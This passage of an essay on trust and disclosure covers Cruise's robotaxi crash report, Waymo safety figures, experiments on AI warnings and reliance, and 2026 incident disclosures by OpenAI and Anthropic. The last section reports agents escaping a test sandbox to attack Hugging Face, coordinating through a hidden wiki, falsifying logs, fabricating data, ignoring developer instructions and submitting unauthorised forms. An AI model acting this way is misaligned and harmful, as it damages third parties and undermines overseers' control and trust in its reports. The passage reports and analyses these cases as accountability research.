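All three fines, totaling $2,112,500, were for the omission. The CPUC had ordered Cruise to answer for incomplete information and misleading public comments. Cruise first offered $75,000, and a CPUC judge asked why it shouldn't pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had kept the agency uninformed. Claims Journal (2024) reports that Cruise then raised its offer to that amount, the maximum. NHTSA said its penalty did not affect its separate investigation into the vehicles, which stayed open. Compensation for the woman was separate from the fines, and ABC7 News' *Cruise fined for delaying report on SF robotaxi dragging incident* (2024) links to a report that Cruise had reached a settlement with her.

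The fines were small compared with the sums involved when GM (2024) announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis* reports that GM had spent nearly $10 billion on them since 2016. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year by stopping, or about $2.7 million a day, so the three fines together were less than one day's savings.

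GM attributed its withdrawal to the time and money needed to expand the business and to an increasingly competitive market, and didn't mention the crash. The crash and the competition are related, because Cruise lost a year in which its rivals could grow. But Cruise's partial disclosure can't explain the whole withdrawal, because running robotaxis was expensive anyway and GM executives had spent more than a year promising that the robotaxis would return (Mathews, 2024).

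Candour might not have saved Cruise's permits, since the DMV's first ground for suspension would have remained. NHTSA, which had the full video on the first day, opened an investigation two weeks later and did not order the cars off the road. The DMV suspended Cruise eleven days after it received the same video. This suggests that Cruise might have faced only an investigation and a software fix if it had been open. The evidence is weak, though, because the two agencies have different powers and NHTSA also complained that nobody had told it about the dragging.

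### Was the loss of trust warranted?

The public had good reason to trust Cruise's honesty less. The company repeated a statement after its leaders learned it was false, and it filed two incomplete reports with a safety regulator. According to NHTSA, Cruise also added details to four of its reports on other crashes, so regulators were right to wonder what else was missing.

The case for less trust in the cars is more complicated. Cruise said this was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. To compare that with human drivers, we can use figures from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmark over about 271 million miles, a difference of 55 crashes. The benchmark is therefore about

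55 / 0.95 ≈ 58 crashes, or one per 4.7 million miles.

Cruise's single crash was close to what one would expect from that benchmark. The comparison is rough because it uses later years and other cities, and Cruise's statement covers only pedestrians. One crash is also weak evidence about a rate, so it didn't justify concluding that Cruise's cars were much more dangerous than human drivers.

How the crash happened was more informative than the count, because the same fault could have affected the other cars, which is why Cruise recalled all 950 systems. When engineers asked on 3 October whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, the chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it. The chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise's driverless cars stayed on California's roads for another three weeks, and for part of that time the DMV didn't know there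 was a decision to question. So some loss of trust in the service's safety was warranted, even though the Nissan's driver had caused the crash.

### Waymo's published record

Waymo regularly publishes comparisons of crashes involving its cars and human drivers in five metropolitan areas, regardless of fault. The last two columns below are calculated from the published differences and percentages for the period to June 2026.

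| Type of crash | Fewer than benchmark | Reduction | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 55 | 95% | about 58 | about 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 357 | 82% | about 435 | about 78 |
| Any injury | 841 | 82% | about 1,026 | about 185 |

A count of three could easily have been higher or lower by chance. If such crashes happen independently, the 95 per cent range for the underlying number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 would be about 85 per cent below the benchmark, so chance can't explain most of the difference. A badly chosen benchmark could explain it, for example if the human drivers faced harder roads or worse weather.

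The journal Traffic Injury Prevention accepted an earlier Waymo analysis covering 56.7 million miles, which found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections. Journal reviewers can question the benchmark and the statistics, but they don't normally investigate individual crashes. Some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete, Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*.

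Even a complete count of crashes can leave out what happened in them. Cruise reported its crash to NHTSA within a day, so a table of injury crashes would have included it, but its readers wouldn't have learned that the car drove on with a woman underneath. Waymo's figures are strong evidence about how often its cars hurt people, but they give little indication of how candidly the company describes a particular crash. To judge that, an outside investigator could compare Waymo's written accounts of a random sample of its crashes with the full video and the police reports.

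### Did distrust spread to other companies?

The DMV's order applied only to Cruise, as KQED reported, and Waymo could keep operating in San Francisco. The DMV had the most direct reason of any regulator to be angry, but it did not punish Waymo for Cruise's conduct.

The city made less of a distinction between Cruise and other companies. On the day of the suspension, the San Francisco City Attorney repeated a call for the CPUC to reverse the unlimited expansion of autonomous vehicles in general (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). The city had already asked for safety requirements before the expansion, so Cruise had given it a new argument for an existing position. The argument was partly fair, because if regulators depend on companies to describe their own crashes, one company's misleading account is a reason to check every company's. A resident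 could reasonably conclude this and still think Waymo's cars were safe.

Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, also came under heavy regulatory scrutiny. But Claims Journal attributes the scrutiny to crashes involving their own vehicles, so this isn't good evidence that Cruise's reputation had damaged theirs.

Passengers do not seem to have abandoned Waymo. Its cars had driven 7.1 million miles without a human driver by the time of its December 2023 report and 22.2 million by June 2024, according to The Verge, and more than 270 million by June 2026. By O'Neill's test of conduct, people who choose a driverless taxi over an ordinary one show some trust in it. But the mileage also depends on how many cars Waymo runs and in how many cities, so it doesn't measure how much trust grew.

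Mileage also can't show what pedestrians think, and they can't opt out of sharing the road with robotaxis. A poll of pedestrians would work better if it named each company, because a question about "self-driving cars" would combine their views of Cruise and Waymo. It would ask separately whether they would ride in a company's cars, cross the road in front of them, and believe what the company says after a crash. Repeating those questions after good and bad news about each company would show whether distrust of one spread to the other.

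Waymo has grown while keeping a good safety record, but that doesn't show that passengers are responding to the record. They may simply like the price or the quiet ride. A worse record would test whether their trust is warranted, but so far the record has hardly changed. Waymo had 85 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in the 2023 figures and 82 per cent fewer in the 2026 figures.

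## Experiments that tell users about an AI system's limits

Researchers can make an AI assistant worse and watch what its users do, which nobody can do with Waymo's cars and their passengers. Because researchers know which of the assistant's answers are right, they can measure calibration directly. They can also compare what people say about a system with their reliance on it, meaning whether they act on its answers.

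In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people tend to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when they would do better to keep using it. Researchers have since followed up by asking whether telling people about a system's limits leads them to rely on it about as much as they should.

### Five introductions to a skin-cancer tool

Ventura and colleagues showed 418 people in Britain 15 predictions each from a program that estimates whether a skin lesion is melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Each prediction came with a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for how familiar this kind of image was to the program, and a map of the areas of the image that most influenced the prediction. Participants rated each prediction from 0 to 100 for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy. The first two ratings were so similar that the researchers combined them. Those who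 estimated accuracy best earned a bonus, which encouraged careful judgment without rewarding trust.

Before the task, each participant got one of five introductions at random. They contained:

- no example predictions;
- two examples in which the program was confident;
- two examples in which it was not confident;
- one example of each kind;
- one example of each kind, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction a lot, although the lesion was the same.

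The researchers computed calibration as the distance between a participant's ratings and the program's actual performance. They used six measures of performance, including overall accuracy, accuracy on the cases the participant saw, and recall (the share of real melanomas that the program caught). The same person can be well calibrated by one measure and badly by another.

Only the last introduction, which disclosed the limitation, had a reliable effect, and it raised trust. People who received it gave the predictions an average trust rating of 73.1, compared with 66.8 among those who saw no examples. They also estimated the program's accuracy about 6 points higher. The two groups' calibration differed significantly on three of six measures for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy. Their trust in the system as a whole also differed, but not after the researchers controlled for factors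 such as how readily people trusted AI to begin with.

Even the effect on case-by-case ratings may have come from a fuller introduction rather than from the limitation itself, because the group that learned about the limitation did not differ significantly from the group that saw one example of each kind. The rise in trust was not obviously a mistake, since average trust in every group was statistically indistinguishable from the accuracy of the cases people had seen. But the disclosure did not make users more cautious, as a developer might have expected it to.

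The cases people saw and the introductions they were given had similar, small influences on how much they trusted the system. Which of the five sets of 15 cases people saw explained 6.4 per cent of the variation in their trust ratings, and the introductions explained another 5.4 per cent. The set explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how well people's trust was calibrated, and the introductions only about 3 per cent more, but part of this result is arithmetic. If everyone rated every prediction 70, people whose set was 70 per cent accurate would be perfectly calibrated and people whose set was 50 per cent accurate would be 20 points off. The set would then explain all the variation in calibration, although nobody had learned anything from it. The trust ratings are therefore a better guide to what people learned.

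Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases. A likely reason is that participants never found out which predictions were right.

### What people learn when someone marks the answers

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested how much this feedback matters. Students answered hard two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it. The assistant was right on all of the first four questions for some students and wrong on all four for others. The researchers then measured how often students switched to its answer on the fifth question when they had originally chosen the other one.

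| Experiment | Did people see the correct answer after each conversation? | Adopted the fifth answer after four right ones | Adopted the fifth answer after four wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second (128 people) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third (420 people) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third (420 people) | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much more on the assistant that had been right. Without feedback, the gap in reliance between the two assistants, 38 versus 48 per cent, was not statistically significant. The percentages are lower in the third experiment because its fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, while in the first two experiments it was one they had been unsure of.

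The instructions in the first two experiments also gave everyone a general disclaimer that the adviser might not always be correct and told them to think critically. Without feedback, 89 per cent still followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row. The warning was true but didn't help them work out whether their own assistant was unreliable.

In the second experiment, people who had talked to the consistently wrong assistant rated it as wrong more often than those who had talked to the consistently right one, by 4.0 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale. But they followed its advice just as often, so a survey of stated trust would have suggested better judgement than their behaviour showed.

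Even without feedback, participants could partly tell true arguments from false ones on questions they felt confident about. On their first question, before the assistant had a track record, it persuaded 84 per cent of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. Participants may have known enough about these subjects to notice a bad argument, as the Cumbrian farmers did when scientists talked about sheep. When participants were unsure of the subject, true answers were no more persuasive than false ones.

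A good record can also make people easier to mislead. In the third experiment the assistant's fifth answer was always wrong, and two-thirds of the people who had seen it give four right answers abandoned a correct answer of their own in favour of the assistant's. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) reports a similar result. When researchers replaced an accurate assistant with a deceptive one without telling participants, accuracy fell to around 20 per cent on questions about video segments that participants had not watched. This trust was unwarranted by Jacovi and colleagues' strict definition, because people kept accepting the assistant's answers after it had become much worse. But their trust rested on good evidence, and nobody had given them any reason to think the assistant had changed.

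### Less trust, or a better eye for mistakes?

A warning can lower trust in every answer, or it can help people discriminate, which means accepting right answers more often than wrong ones. Only discrimination reliably helps. Suppose an AI system gets 80 per cent of questions right and its user, working alone, would get 50 per cent. If the user accepts 90 per cent of its answers, whether they are right or wrong, and works out the rest, the share they get right is

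0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77.

A warning that cuts acceptance to 70 per cent across the board changes this to

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71.

The user is now more cautious and makes more mistakes. Suppose a different warning leaves acceptance of right answers at 90 per cent but cuts acceptance of wrong ones to 40 per cent. The user then gets

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.82.

The numbers are invented, but they show why a fall in trust does not by itself prove that a warning worked. A general fall in reliance helps only people who would do better without the system. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people using a chatbot to look up information, those who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

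Telling people how often an AI system is right does not seem to be enough to make them use it well. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that an AI system had been right about 76 per cent of the time. Participants got 37.0 per cent of the questions right on their own and 49.8 per cent after seeing the system's answers, though they could have expected to get about 76 per cent by copying every answer. This comparison can't show whether knowing the accuracy figure helped. Explanations of the answers then made participants more confident but not more accurate.

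Ventura and colleagues also told participants how accurate the skin-cancer tool was overall, but participants' ratings did not simply follow that figure. They cite earlier experiments in which observed accuracy often influenced people more than stated accuracy. A more basic limit is that even someone who fully believes an overall accuracy rate doesn't know which answers are wrong.

### Disclaimers and warning banners

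Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, separated the two effects of a warning. They asked 400 Americans to answer two logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. After answering, participants saw advice from a language model, randomly chosen to be good or bad, and answered again. One group saw the advice alone, a second saw it with a reminder to verify the information, and a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted. A fourth saw only the reasoning and had to work out which answer it supported.

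The table shows results for the logic questions when the advice differed from a participant's first answer. A ratio of 1 would mean people followed bad advice as readily as good advice.

| Form of advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

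Highlighting and leaving out the answer made people follow bad advice less, but they seemed to follow good advice less too. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, and only on the logic questions. This is weak evidence for the simplest and cheapest kind of warning. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio with that of the plain advice twelve times, counting three ways of scoring the jar estimates, and only this comparison was significant (p = .04). One such result in twelve could easily be luck. The disclaimer also did not significantly raise the share of logic questions that people got right.

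The effect of a warning may also wear off. Bo and colleagues point out that users can learn to ignore a warning that appears every time, and suggest showing it only where errors are especially likely. Their participants saw the warning four times, while a daily chatbot user may see the same one thousands of times.

Other warnings changed what people thought of a chatbot without changing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that researchers had instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Others saw the same warning with an added statement that this can damage relationships and well-being.

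Both banners lowered trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw them were about as convinced that they had been in the right as people who saw no banner, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The banners could still have reduced how right people thought they were by up to about 0.2 standard deviations, which would be a small benefit. A company that measured only trust would have concluded that the banners were protecting its users.

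The banner was visible at the moment of risk, but its text was the same whether the chatbot flattered the user or gave a fair account. It also left people feeling just as understood and validated as before, and flattery may work through those feelings. Someone can know that a friend always takes their side and still enjoy hearing that they were right.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that messages about the risks of chatbots changed how much people seeking health information trusted chatbots, but not how confident they felt about deciding when to rely on them. Explaining how chatbots generate answers did not increase that confidence either. Unlike a warning about smoking, which implies that people should quit, a warning that chatbots make mistakes leaves users to decide whether to believe a particular answer about a particular medicine.

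### Uncertainty shown with each answer

Expressions of uncertainty could work better than a fixed warning because they can vary from one answer to the next. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of showing uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Each of the other three groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words.

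Shading the words made people agree with the AI on 73 per cent of questions instead of 67 per cent. The other two displays did not change agreement significantly but made people less confident in their final answers. None of the displays significantly improved accuracy or widened the gap between agreement with right answers and with wrong ones.

Scores for each step also discouraged checking. People clicked a link to a source on 32 per cent of questions, down from 56 per cent, and searched the web on 25 per cent, down from 34 per cent. By contrast, Prajod and colleagues had found that labels disclosing AI use in news led readers to check sources more. The news labels gave readers a reason to look elsewhere, whereas a detailed chart of the system's uncertainty may have made people think somebody had already checked. By O'Neill's standard the scores made things worse, because people replaced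 evidence they could examine with the system's assessment of itself.

The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were not very good. Language models are often confident when they are wrong, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the models' own estimates instead of selecting accurate ones. Their results show how current uncertainty displays affect people, but they don't show that people would ignore better ones.

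*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. In one part of the study, 210 people read records of a puzzle game in which a "worker" followed a "helper's" instructions to place pieces, and judged the worker's latest move. When the worker's messages were generic, people accepted 79 per cent of right moves and 78 per cent of wrong ones. When the messages were hedged, they accepted 74 per cent of right moves but only 36 per cent of wrong ones.

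Sounding unsure was not enough to produce this. In an exploratory "self-hedged" version, the worker seemed about equally unsure, with an apparent confidence of 57 out of 100 compared with 59, but people accepted 60 per cent of right moves and 50 per cent of wrong ones. A plausible explanation is that hedging helps only when it appears mainly on wrong moves. Each version had only about 42 participants, so other researchers need to repeat the comparison.

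Wording can also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kim and others in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal phrase about uncertainty worked less well. Fluent explanations can undo the benefit. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied more on an AI system's predictions when they came with explanations, but much of the increase was in reliance on wrong predictions.

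The two clearest successes were feedback, which helped people tell a reliable assistant from an unreliable one, and well-placed hedging, which helped them tell a right move from a wrong one. Both gave people information that differed between the cases they had to tell apart, which a fixed disclaimer can't do.

### From a chatbot's answers to a company's conduct

These results are hard to apply to public trust in AI companies because the public gets so little feedback. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments saw the correct answer within minutes, four times in a row. Citizens almost never find out whether a laboratory's safety tests were thorough or its monitors caught what they should have. An independent investigation can provide feedback on a company's statements, as the released records did for Cruise, but citizens might wait years for four such findings about one company.

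Even people who use AI systems all day don't reliably find out about serious failures. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users about 23 ways AI agents can depart from users' expectations. The failures users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Of the 16 users asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but only 5 of the 17 asked about agents getting around a security control had known it to happen. This may be rarer, but users are also much less likely to see it when it happens.

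People also learn very little from daily use about how well a developer protects its model from theft or tests it for dangerous behaviour. Some may trust the developer's safety work because the chatbot is good at recipes, but none of these experiments measured how often this happens.

Judging a company also means judging its honesty, and people found honesty hard to judge even with feedback. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked participants why their assistant had said incorrect things. Those who had used the consistently wrong assistant rated honest error at 5.7 out of 7 and deliberate instruction to mislead at 5.9. They could tell that it was often wrong, but not that somebody had told it to mislead them. A member of the public who reads that a company's safety claim was false has to make the same judgment with less evidence.

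Citizens judging a laboratory also have no obvious counterpart to accepting or rejecting an AI assistant's answer. They make only a few decisions that depend on a laboratory's safety practice, such as which product to use or whether to support a new law, and they rarely learn how those decisions turned out. To test whether people can tell careful companies from careless ones, researchers could invent a laboratory of each kind and have participants read a series of incident reports from both. Half the participants would also see an independent investigator's verdict after every report. If the result with AI assistants carries over, trust in the two laboratories would diverge mainly among the participants who saw the verdicts.

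## How OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their own models misbehaving. Outsiders can seldom check what an AI company says about itself, but they could check some of these accounts. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which reported the attack before OpenAI did. Researchers later found a second incident that OpenAI had not announced.

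| Date in 2026 | Who made it public | What they revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An automated break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its agents were involved |
| 26 August | OpenAI; separately, METR and Redwood Research | Full reports on the break-in |
| 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters | OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board |
| 16 September | OpenAI | Six more incidents, and a framework for reporting such cases |
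| By 10 October | Anthropic | A false tip to a police website, and forms sent to a government website |

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test got onto the internet, shared their methods with one another and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the incident first, in a blog post on 16 July. OpenAI announced its involvement five days later, on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains the gap by reporting that the company's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July and its investigators connected this to Hugging Face on 20 July.

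If those dates are right, OpenAI admitted its part within about a day of discovering it. Cruise took three weeks to describe the dragging publicly, and TEPCO took two months to say "meltdown". But OpenAI's speed is only modest evidence of honesty, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and a company that expects investigators to trace an attack to it loses less by coming forward.

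OpenAI's August account contains better evidence. The company wrote that in late May, about six weeks before the attack, one of its teams had noticed agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity crashed an internal server on 4 July, the leaders who handled the response didn't know about the message board. Their repairs happened to wipe it, the tests resumed, and the agents had built a new one by 8 July. Outsiders could hardly have discovered that staff had missed these warnings. A company that cared only about its image would have left this out, unless it expected a court to uncover it.

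OpenAI published these details under pressure. Its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions on 23 July, and the company then promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence.

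OpenAI published the full report 36 days after the first announcement. People had asked in July how the model had rationalised its behaviour, and OpenAI answered by quoting the reasoning agents wrote as they worked. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky", and then returned to its goal. Others refused to take part. Readers can't tell how common each response was from the company's chosen quotations alone, so it matters that outsiders had access to more of the record.

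### An outside investigation on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI let three researchers study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and worked from about 1,300 records of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. It could also remove any non-public information from their report, except a general description of the scope and terms.

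Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had got the answers honestly. Early news reports had said that the agents were trying to steal the answers, but the investigation found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. Some agents had learned to falsify parts of their own records, and about 7 per cent of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. This is a more serious problem than stolen answers for a company that relies on such records to monitor its models.

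Critics thought the terms were too narrow. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the exercise to a plane crash investigation in which the wreckage is gone and the investigators have only days to read the logs. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said METR's access depends entirely on OpenAI, so METR has a reason to avoid displeasing the company.

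Wijk and colleagues concede part of Krueger's point. They write that they knew their work might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. The findings are therefore probably sound, though worded gently. The complaint about time is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI twice invited the investigators back, the second time to give them fuller records after they had pointed out gaps.

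The agreement's limited scope is a more serious problem. Greenblatt's (2026) summary lists what the agreement excluded, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into the systems, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI was most reassuring on these subjects. It reported that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. It also reported that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

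Both claims may be true, but METR and Redwood did not check them. OpenAI also says it used hindsight from the investigation to make a monitor better at detecting this kind of behaviour. If the monitors in its reassuring test included that improvement, the test overstates how well OpenAI's monitors would have done in July. A fair test would use the monitors as they were on 7 July, or try the current ones on an incident that nobody had used to improve them.

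### The wiki incident

On 4 September, Reuters and a group of outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming wiki, to exchange tips on cheating in tests. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard* names the researchers as Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. They found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, and about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

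OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says that, according to Reuters, the company's leaders had known for weeks and hid it while they dealt with Hugging Face. The researchers had separate evidence that OpenAI knew. Visitors linked to the company had looked at the wiki before the agents' activity abruptly stopped.

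According to Nolan, unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that leaves most of the accusation unanswered because it doesn't cover executives who aren't lawyers. However, readers can't identify or question the employees who made the accusation.

OpenAI had come close to describing the incident in its August report, which said it had found "rare cases" during training in which agents left notes in an external system and other agents began using it to collaborate. The report illustrated this with an invented web address, but didn't mention the wiki or that agents had made thousands of edits to a site that belonged to somebody else. "Rare" may be accurate as a share of all training runs, but few readers would have guessed the scale from that word. If leaders really had known for weeks by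 4 September, they probably knew when OpenAI published the report.

OpenAI replied that the wiki incident was a case of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers had not intended, and that it resembled cases OpenAI had already disclosed. It added that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. The Next Web sees a real difference between the wiki incident, which looked to OpenAI like a research finding, and the attack on Hugging Face, which compromised another company's security.

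This is a fair point about the models, since someone who knew that agents had built message boards inside OpenAI learned little about their tendencies from hearing that they had also built one outside. It is a much weaker point about disclosure, because DseWiki's moderators had the same kind of claim to an explanation from OpenAI as an injured patient has to one from a hospital, regardless of what OpenAI owed the general public. The moderators were deleting the agents' pages in June, and an agent responded by directing other agents to a backup page.

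Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Representative Greg Casar had also written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. If OpenAI sent the report after 4 September, it was responding to exposure, but if it did so earlier, it had considered the incident serious enough to report to a regulator without telling Congress or the public.

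### OpenAI's reporting framework

Twelve days after the wiki story, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which introduces six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour and a procedure for deciding which cases to disclose. The company intends to publish such reports regularly, according to KSL's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*.

In *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, Fried and Sabin (2026) describe how it works. Any employee may flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks:

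- **Ready for disclosure:** OpenAI reports the case publicly within six business days.
- **Minor investigation:** OpenAI reports it within 12 business days.
- **Larger investigation:** disclosure takes longer. This track is generally for complex cases that involve third parties.

OpenAI may publish a first notice before it has finished investigating, and may delay details because of security, legal or responsible-disclosure obligations. Responsible disclosure is the custom of keeping a software flaw private until the software's maintainers can fix it. If reviewers overrule an employee who thinks the company should disclose a case, the employee can take the matter to senior leadership. OpenAI says its procedure is to favour transparency when the importance of a case is uncertain.

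The procedure would have helped less with the two best-known incidents than its deadlines suggest, because both involved third parties and would probably have gone on the slowest track. The full report on the Hugging Face incident came 27 business days after OpenAI identified its agents. That seems reasonable for an attack this complicated, especially since OpenAI gave a first notice after one day. For the wiki incident, the same track could have allowed weeks of silence unless somebody chose to issue an early notice.

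The appeal route has a similar weakness. If Reuters is right, senior leaders already knew about the wiki and had decided not to announce it, so an employee who appealed to them would have been asking them to reverse their own decision. An appeal to someone outside the company, such as the kind of independent assessor O'Neill proposes, would be a stronger check.

The new procedure also depends on employees recognising a case when they see one. The team that noticed the message board in May could have flagged it under this procedure, but might not have, because OpenAI says nobody yet understood what it implied. Since anyone can now flag a case, the decision at least no longer depends on one manager seeing its importance.

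The six incidents released with the framework were less dramatic than the break-in:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions to itself in summaries of its work, including directions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes, invented missing historical data and hid mismatches between sources.
- A model looked for other people's exposed access keys on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to use disposable email accounts. When it still couldn't get the company earnings data it needed, it made the data up.
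- In October and January, models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites without asking the user.
- Models in separate training exercises exchanged requests and answers through an internal OpenAI server.
- Agents put a workbook on public hosting sites so that other agents could fetch it, although their instructions allowed only local files.

Fried and Sabin date the earliest of the six cases to October, 11 months before publication, while OpenAI says it observed all six within the last six months. Both can be right if OpenAI noticed the October upload only in the spring or later. A deadline that starts when an employee flags a case doesn't limit how long the company takes to notice it. OpenAI could make its promptness easier to judge by giving the date each case happened, the date staff noticed it, and the date the company published it.

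The figure of 27 summaries, like the raw reports of deaths after vaccination, is hard to interpret without a total. The behaviour was common if OpenAI checked 100 summaries and extremely rare if it checked 10 million. OpenAI gave more context in the August report, where it stated that before the incident its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Readers could see from these figures that impossible tasks had a lot to do with the agents' behaviour.

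### What Anthropic reported

In July, METR said Anthropic had reported cases similar to OpenAI's, in which agents escaped a restricted environment to cheat on tasks (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), published on 10 October, describes two further cases. On 18 July Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website's system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. In the second case, a model should have stopped before submitting forms to a government website but submitted them. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

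The public heard about the Philadelphia tip up to 12 weeks after it happened. OpenAI's two shorter tracks would require faster disclosure, although a case involving a third party might not have qualified for either. Anthropic named the police website, so the police could look for the tip and check its date and wording. It didn't name the other website, so outsiders have to take that account on trust.

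### Marketing, or poor security?

Some people praised the companies' openness. Wijk and colleagues called OpenAI "very forthcoming" and thought its decision to involve outsiders set a strong precedent. OpenAI had also disclosed in July that an internal model, famous for disproving a mathematical conjecture, had behaved in unwanted ways that tests had not caught. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi responded that alarmism was not the solution, but that the right amount of alarm "is not zero".

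Cynics can read the same disclosures as advertising, since a model that can break into another company must be powerful. ABC News introduced its Associated Press timeline by saying that other AI companies had "jumped on the bandwagon" with their own concerning events. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, written by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, said that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the break-in implied.

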